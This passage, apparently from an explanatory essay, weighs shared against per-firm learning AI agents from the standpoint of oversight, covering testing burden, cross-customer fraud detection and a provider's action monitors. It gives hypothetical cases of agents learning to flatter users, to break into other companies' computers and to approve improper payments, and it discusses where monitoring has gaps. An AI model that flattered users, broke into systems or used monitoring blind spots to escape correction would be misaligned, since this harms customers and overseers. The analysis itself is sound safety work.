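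On average, the same number of firms are affected whether they share one model or each has its own. Separate models are safer when simultaneous failures do more damage than the same failures spread over time, as with payroll, where unaffected firms and spare accountants can help out. They are more dangerous when one failure is enough to hurt everyone. For example, a shared model probably won't learn to break into other companies' computers in a given month, but at least one of 10,000 separate models almost certainly will.

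The learners wouldn't be fully independent either, because they would start from the same base model and use the same learning algorithm. If that algorithm rewards whatever users praise, 10,000 agents can each learn to flatter users without communicating with each other.

Separating the agents' learning makes testing much harder. If every agent updates weekly, the provider has one model to test each week under pooling and 10,000 under separation. It could test a random 1% of them, but if 20 agents had learned to approve payments they shouldn't, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including one. The firms could run their own tests, though a small wholesaler would probably run whatever tests its AI supplier provided.

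Some problems are visible only when someone can compare customers. Suppose a scammer discovers that learning agents will accept a fake bank account for a supplier after three polite reminders, and tries this once at each of 300 wholesalers. Each firm finds one wrong payment and assumes it was an ordinary mistake. A provider that could see all 300 would recognize the fraud within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have built systems for customers who hold their own data that report an alert without the underlying conversation. Such systems could help the provider spot some of these patterns if they looked for habits the agents have learned as well as for misuse.

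Anthropic can see everything its own agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a monitor that screens every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system that reviews activity afterward, partly to catch behavior that develops gradually across several agents. By the company's count, the monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. No customer could watch for such behavior across firms, and a provider that couldn't see its customers' sessions would struggle to.

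That oversight is possible because the agents all work for one company, but this also exposes them to a common failure. Customer data isolation keeps Firm A's lessons away from Firm B, but it does not separate the provider's own agents from one another. If a learning upgrade let those agents share what they learned, a bad habit could reach all 30,000 before any customer received the new version.
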